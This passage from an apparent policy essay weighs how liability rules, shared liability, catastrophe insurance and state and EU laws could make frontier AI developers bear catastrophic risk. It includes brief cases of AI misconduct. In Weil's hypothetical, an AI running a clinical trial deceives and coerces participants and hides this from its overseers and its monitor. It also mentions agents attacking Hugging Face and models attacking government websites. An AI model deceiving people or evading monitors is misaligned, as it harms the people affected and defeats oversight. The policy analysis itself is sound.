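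A company that ran every test its own policy promised, and kept the records, has a good answer to a charge of carelessness. If it skipped one, American courts will often let a jury hear about it, although breaking one's own rule is not automatically negligent. Lawyers for Bowen Wan's family are already using OpenAI's published rules for its models against the company.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A missed goal is much easier to defend in court than a broken commitment, and Anthropic calls the items on its Roadmap "public goals". But Anthropic has also published a table that lists its own plans beside the stronger measures it believes would keep the risk reliably low. After a disaster, the victims' lawyers could show a jury that table and ask why the company had settled for its own plans. Anthropic would answer that it had said all along it could not do the rest alone. It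 isn't clear which side the jury would take.

The company can't undo this effect by amending the policy. If it replaces version 2.2 with version 3.0, a court can still read version 2.2 and ask what the company knew when it made the change.

### What survives if the company can rewrite the policy

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its promises whenever it likes, because he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. But the company then amended the new version four times in less than five months. The board has to approve each change in consultation with the Trust, but Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A promise that the company could weaken only after, say, six months' notice would be harder to abandon in the week a model turned out to be dangerous.

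A company can change its safety framework more easily than it can undo the work people have already done under it. Once the company has built filters, they remain available even if it drops the promise that led to them, and it has less to gain by releasing a model without them. Staff who have learned to run a difficult test can still run it. A framework is therefore most useful against dangers the company has not recognised, because it gets people to look for them. Even a purely selfish company would want to find those dangers.

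Safety frameworks add little when the danger is obvious, because self-interest would usually stop the release anyway. They help somewhat when there is a small chance of very large harm, by getting a company to adopt safeguards it can afford but might otherwise put off. They can't be relied on to stop a dangerous release that the company expects to profit from, which is the kind the public most needs somebody to stop.

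Making the promise stricter does not easily solve this. As long as the company judges its own models, a strict promise gives it a reason to find that a model is below the threshold. A milder promise makes it easier to report the danger honestly, but leaves the company free to release the model anyway. Getting both honest findings and firm consequences requires someone outside the company to check the findings or impose the consequences. Karnofsky, who designed Anthropic's milder promise, agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

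## What can law and insurance add to self-interest?

A company that judges its own models under its own policy can usually find a way to do whatever is most profitable. Lawmakers can change what is most profitable by making the company bear more of the cost of any harm its models do. They can also require it to disclose the danger to outsiders before a release, or give someone else the power to stop the release. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to shift more of the cost of harm to developers, none yet tried on AI. Laws already in force impose some requirements for disclosure or outside control.

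### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Damages deter a company too little when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making the company pay for the risk earlier, when its system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe it had risked.

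In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is

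0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation. A large developer could pay $2 billion, but it could never pay $1 trillion.

These damages are the right size only if the small failure is nearly certain to come first. If it had a one in ten chance of happening, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion, so the court would have to award $20 billion. At one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly for catastrophes that give no warning, though he sees no strong reason to think they are typical. A catastrophe caused by a model's help with a pathogen may be one of them, since people who try and fail don't tell anyone.

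Liability also works only if somebody sues. Under Weil's rule, Hugging Face could have asked a court to consider how much worse the attack by OpenAI's agents might have been. Hugging Face's chief executive was forgiving, but he might have been less so if the company could have won a few billion dollars.

The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If one expert put it at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.02 per cent, the award would be $2 billion or $200 million, and nothing that happened later would show who was right. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. His reply is partly fair, but a regulator can require a cheap filter without deciding between the two estimates, while a jury has to pick a figure.

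The law would also have to change. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but they would find it harder to allow such large multiples, because judges derive the limit on them from the constitutional right to due process.

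Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, so a company could not escape liability by showing that it had taken the usual care. It would then have a reason to look for dangers that nobody else had recognised. But he admits that lawsuits can't reach some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for that.

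### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. American insurers already do something similar. When one fails, the others in the same state help pay its customers' claims.

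Suppose a company worth $800 billion does $2 trillion of harm. It loses everything, and four equally risky rivals owe the remaining $1.2 trillion, or $300 billion each. If a rival could reduce the chance of this disaster by 1 percentage point, for example by giving the company a better filter, it would save $3 billion on average. Friedman hopes that developers would therefore share safety tools and agree to outside audits. Owners of American nuclear reactors share some of the cost of one another's accidents, and they watch each other closely.

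One objection is that careful companies would subsidize careless ones. Friedman would charge safer companies less, using a formula that might include computing power, parameter count and revenue from AI. But these mostly measure size, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small one with none.

A company might also take less care if its rivals will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. The company then has as much reason to be careful as it did before, but no more. Any improvement has to come from the rivals, who can't inspect its models or stop its releases unless a contract or a law lets them.

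Shared liability could even make a race worse. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $1,000 billion from its own catastrophe but only $200 billion from its rival's did better to hold back, even if the rival raced. Now suppose that shared liability raises its loss from the rival's catastrophe to $600 billion. Holding back costs $60 billion on average, and racing costs

0.06 × 1,000 + 0.06 × 600 − 44 = $52 billion.

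Shared liability could slow the race, as Friedman expects, if the companies can restrain each other. If they can't, it may speed the race up, because each company will pay for much of the damage whichever one causes it, and so does better to race.

### Insurance before release

A government could also make developers insure against catastrophe before they release a model, so that bankruptcy would not spare them the cost.

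In an earlier example, a company worth $800 billion released a model with a 2 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm, because it stood to gain $20 billion and its own expected loss was only $16 billion. An insurer that had to cover all the harm would charge at least $100 billion, so the company would not release the model.

Weil supports a requirement of this kind, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough money to cover the losses itself. The insurer would in effect have a veto, and it would have a good reason to look for hidden dangers, because it would lose money from an accident and has no launch date to meet.

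No insurer could pay $5 trillion, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry might be too small to cover a catastrophe. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the government provide the cover instead and charge every developer a fee that reflects its risk. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say, and a scoring rule would reward answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts do best under this rule by answering honestly, even when nobody can check their answers.

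Insurers' main difficulty is a lack of data. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains that insurers set prices from a stable record of past losses, which a new and fast-changing technology doesn't have. Trout's survey would use expert opinion instead, but if one expert puts a risk at 0.2 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the fees based on their estimates would also differ tenfold.

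A government might also set the fee too low because it wants to help the industry. For decades, the American flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. If the government charged the company in the example $5 billion and covered its expected loss of $16 billion, the company would be more willing to release the model than it would be without insurance.

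AI Frontiers proposes to sell the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors' money goes into a separate fund that keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined kind of catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. An independent rating of each developer's safety would help set its interest rate, so a careless company would pay more.

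The first bonds would be small. AI Frontiers estimates that investors who expected to lose 2 per cent of their money a year would want interest of 10 to 14 per cent, because the risk is so unfamiliar. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

Even $500 million is one ten-thousandth of $5 trillion, and Anthropic could already pay far more than that. Bonds of this size would do nothing about harms too large for a company to pay for, and a few million dollars of extra interest wouldn't worry a developer that takes in billions every quarter. The bonds might be more useful as information, because if investors refused to buy them at any plausible price, the public would learn that people with money at stake thought the risk was higher than the company had assumed.

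Insurance can also make companies less careful, depending on what triggers the payment. One possible trigger is a court judgment, which identifies the right company, but victims and investors may wait years for it. AI Frontiers also considers paying out once losses across the industry reach a certain level. This avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one company's failure over all of them, so each has less reason to prevent its own.

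### What developers have to disclose

The American state laws don't try to make a company pay for the whole harm. They deal mainly with danger that outsiders can't see.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will be involved, in certain ways such as giving expert help with a weapon, in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

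A company could follow all these rules and still release an obviously dangerous model. It could write a framework that allowed the release and publish its alarming test results when it released the model. If its existing framework prohibited the release, it could change the framework on the day of release and publish the reason up to 30 days later. But it could not lawfully mislead the public about the danger, and the published results would help any victims who sued.

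New York nearly went further. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly audit. Lawmakers removed both provisions before the act took effect and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

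New York's amended RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, closely resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident. A large developer may not develop or release a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. This requirement has nothing to do with whether the model is safe, although it resembles a licence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

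Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, imposes a similar duty to publish a report before or at release, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks. An audit could therefore reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but it would be much less useful if the company had never promised enough tests.

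California also protects staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Such reports could help when managers have explained a warning away. An engineer on another team who notices the danger has to rely on more general laws. New York removed its own version of California's protection.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. In California, developers mostly have to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it.

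The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the widest powers. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to send the Commission a report on each new model's risks, normally by the day they release the model.

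| | By the time of release | Independent audit | Can officials stop a release? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework and risk summary | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published framework and risk summary, ownership statement | No | Not because the model is dangerous | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and risk summary | Yearly, from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
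| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and safeguards | Not routinely, but the Commission can test a model | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, a company could cover New York's maximum penalty for a second violation with less than half an hour's revenue. Each violation counts separately, but a thousand violations at $1 million each would still cost only about a twentieth of the $20 billion release in the earlier examples. The fines punish companies for failing to publish, report or follow their own rules. They aren't meant to compensate victims, who have to recover their losses under other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's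 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act.

The European fine is larger, but its maximum is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a growing company. Anthropic's revenue was almost $4.6 billion in 2025, so the most it could have to pay in 2026 is about $140 million, or 18 hours of its third-quarter revenue. At its recent annual revenue rate of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The company would probably worry less about the fine than about losing its European customers if it had to withdraw a model.

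### Who can stop a model?

In June 2026 the American government placed export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that month. These restrictions limit who may receive a technology abroad, but Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers in response, and was selling their successors by September.

The government therefore already has a way to get a model withdrawn, at least when the developer runs it on its own computers. The risk of losing a product days after launch may influence executives more than the risk of a lawsuit years later. But export law exists mainly to keep technology away from foreigners. It doesn't give developers a published safety standard to meet, and officials could use it against a safe model whose maker had annoyed them. It would deter companies better if they could predict when the government would use it.

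Courts can also order a company to stop developing or deploying a model. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They cite as evidence the executives' own warnings and models' attacks on government websites. Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November.

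A court can order a company to stop before any harm occurs, whereas damages come afterward and are limited by what the company can pay. The groups still have a difficult case. Judges rarely halt an entire industry over harm that hasn't happened yet, and an executive's estimate of the danger from AI in general doesn't show that the next model is dangerous. If the groups won, other executives would have a strong reason to keep such estimates to themselves.

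The White House has preferred to ask developers for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

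The accord goes further than the state laws by calling for an outsider to check whether the safeguards work. Illinois's audit is narrower and will not be required until 2028. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that ignored it would pay no fine, and an auditor who found a danger could only tell the company. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later, but it sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

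### What Congress might do

Senators were already discussing a stronger law before the accord. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The federal power to block models would do what New York's original act was meant to do, and would apply to every company selling in the United States.

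Since then, Democrats have won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a group of business leaders has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and for compulsory incident reports and liability rules. More than two dozen members of the House have formed a caucus on AI safety.

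The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that federal attempts to override state laws have so far come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. At the beginning of December, no general federal law yet required American developers to test a model or hold it back.

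### The case against further rules

Rules cost money, though people disagree about how much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so the cost of publishing a risk report for a handful of frontier models must be far smaller.

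The group's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about conflicting rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he warned that different state requirements hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. A single national standard would solve this. But at the same event Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to stop states from acting for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

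Weil argues that government agencies know less about frontier models than the developers do, so some rules will be too strict and others too weak. He adds that rules work well for making companies adopt well-known precautions but poorly for encouraging them to discover new ones.

A power to block releases makes such mistakes more expensive. Suppose that 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a regulator catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones on average. If each dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm, the regulator would prevent

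1.8 × 0.1 × $5 trillion = $900 billion

of expected harm. If each safe model were worth $100 billion to its maker and customers, the regulator would also destroy $980 billion of value, so it would do slightly more harm than good. But a regulator rarely has to block a model for ever. If it only delayed the safe ones, at a tenth of their value, the cost would fall to $98 billion. Whether the power to block is worth having therefore depends heavily on how quickly officials can correct a mistake.

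Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. The state laws mostly avoid this because their heavier duties begin at $500 million of revenue. Compulsory insurance would be harder on newcomers. Anthropic could set aside $10 billion to cover its own losses, while a start-up with an equally safe model would have to buy cover from insurers unfamiliar with it. Exempting the start-up would also be risky, because damages are least likely to deter a small company with little to lose.

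Foreign rivals are the hardest problem. When he signed the accord, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and his administration has resisted broad regulation partly because it fears falling behind China. American courts can't easily collect damages from a Chinese company. Weil suggests a treaty under which each country would enforce the other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible. Lawmakers can regulate foreign companies that sell in their country, as the EU does, but this won't stop a criminal from downloading a model that a foreign developer has published.

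The risk that regulation helps less careful competitors depends on the rule. Requiring an American developer to stop for two years could hand the lead to a company with weaker safeguards. Requiring it to test a model, publish the result and fix any problems found takes weeks rather than years. Software makers can also use those weeks to repair flaws in their products before a similar foreign model arrives.
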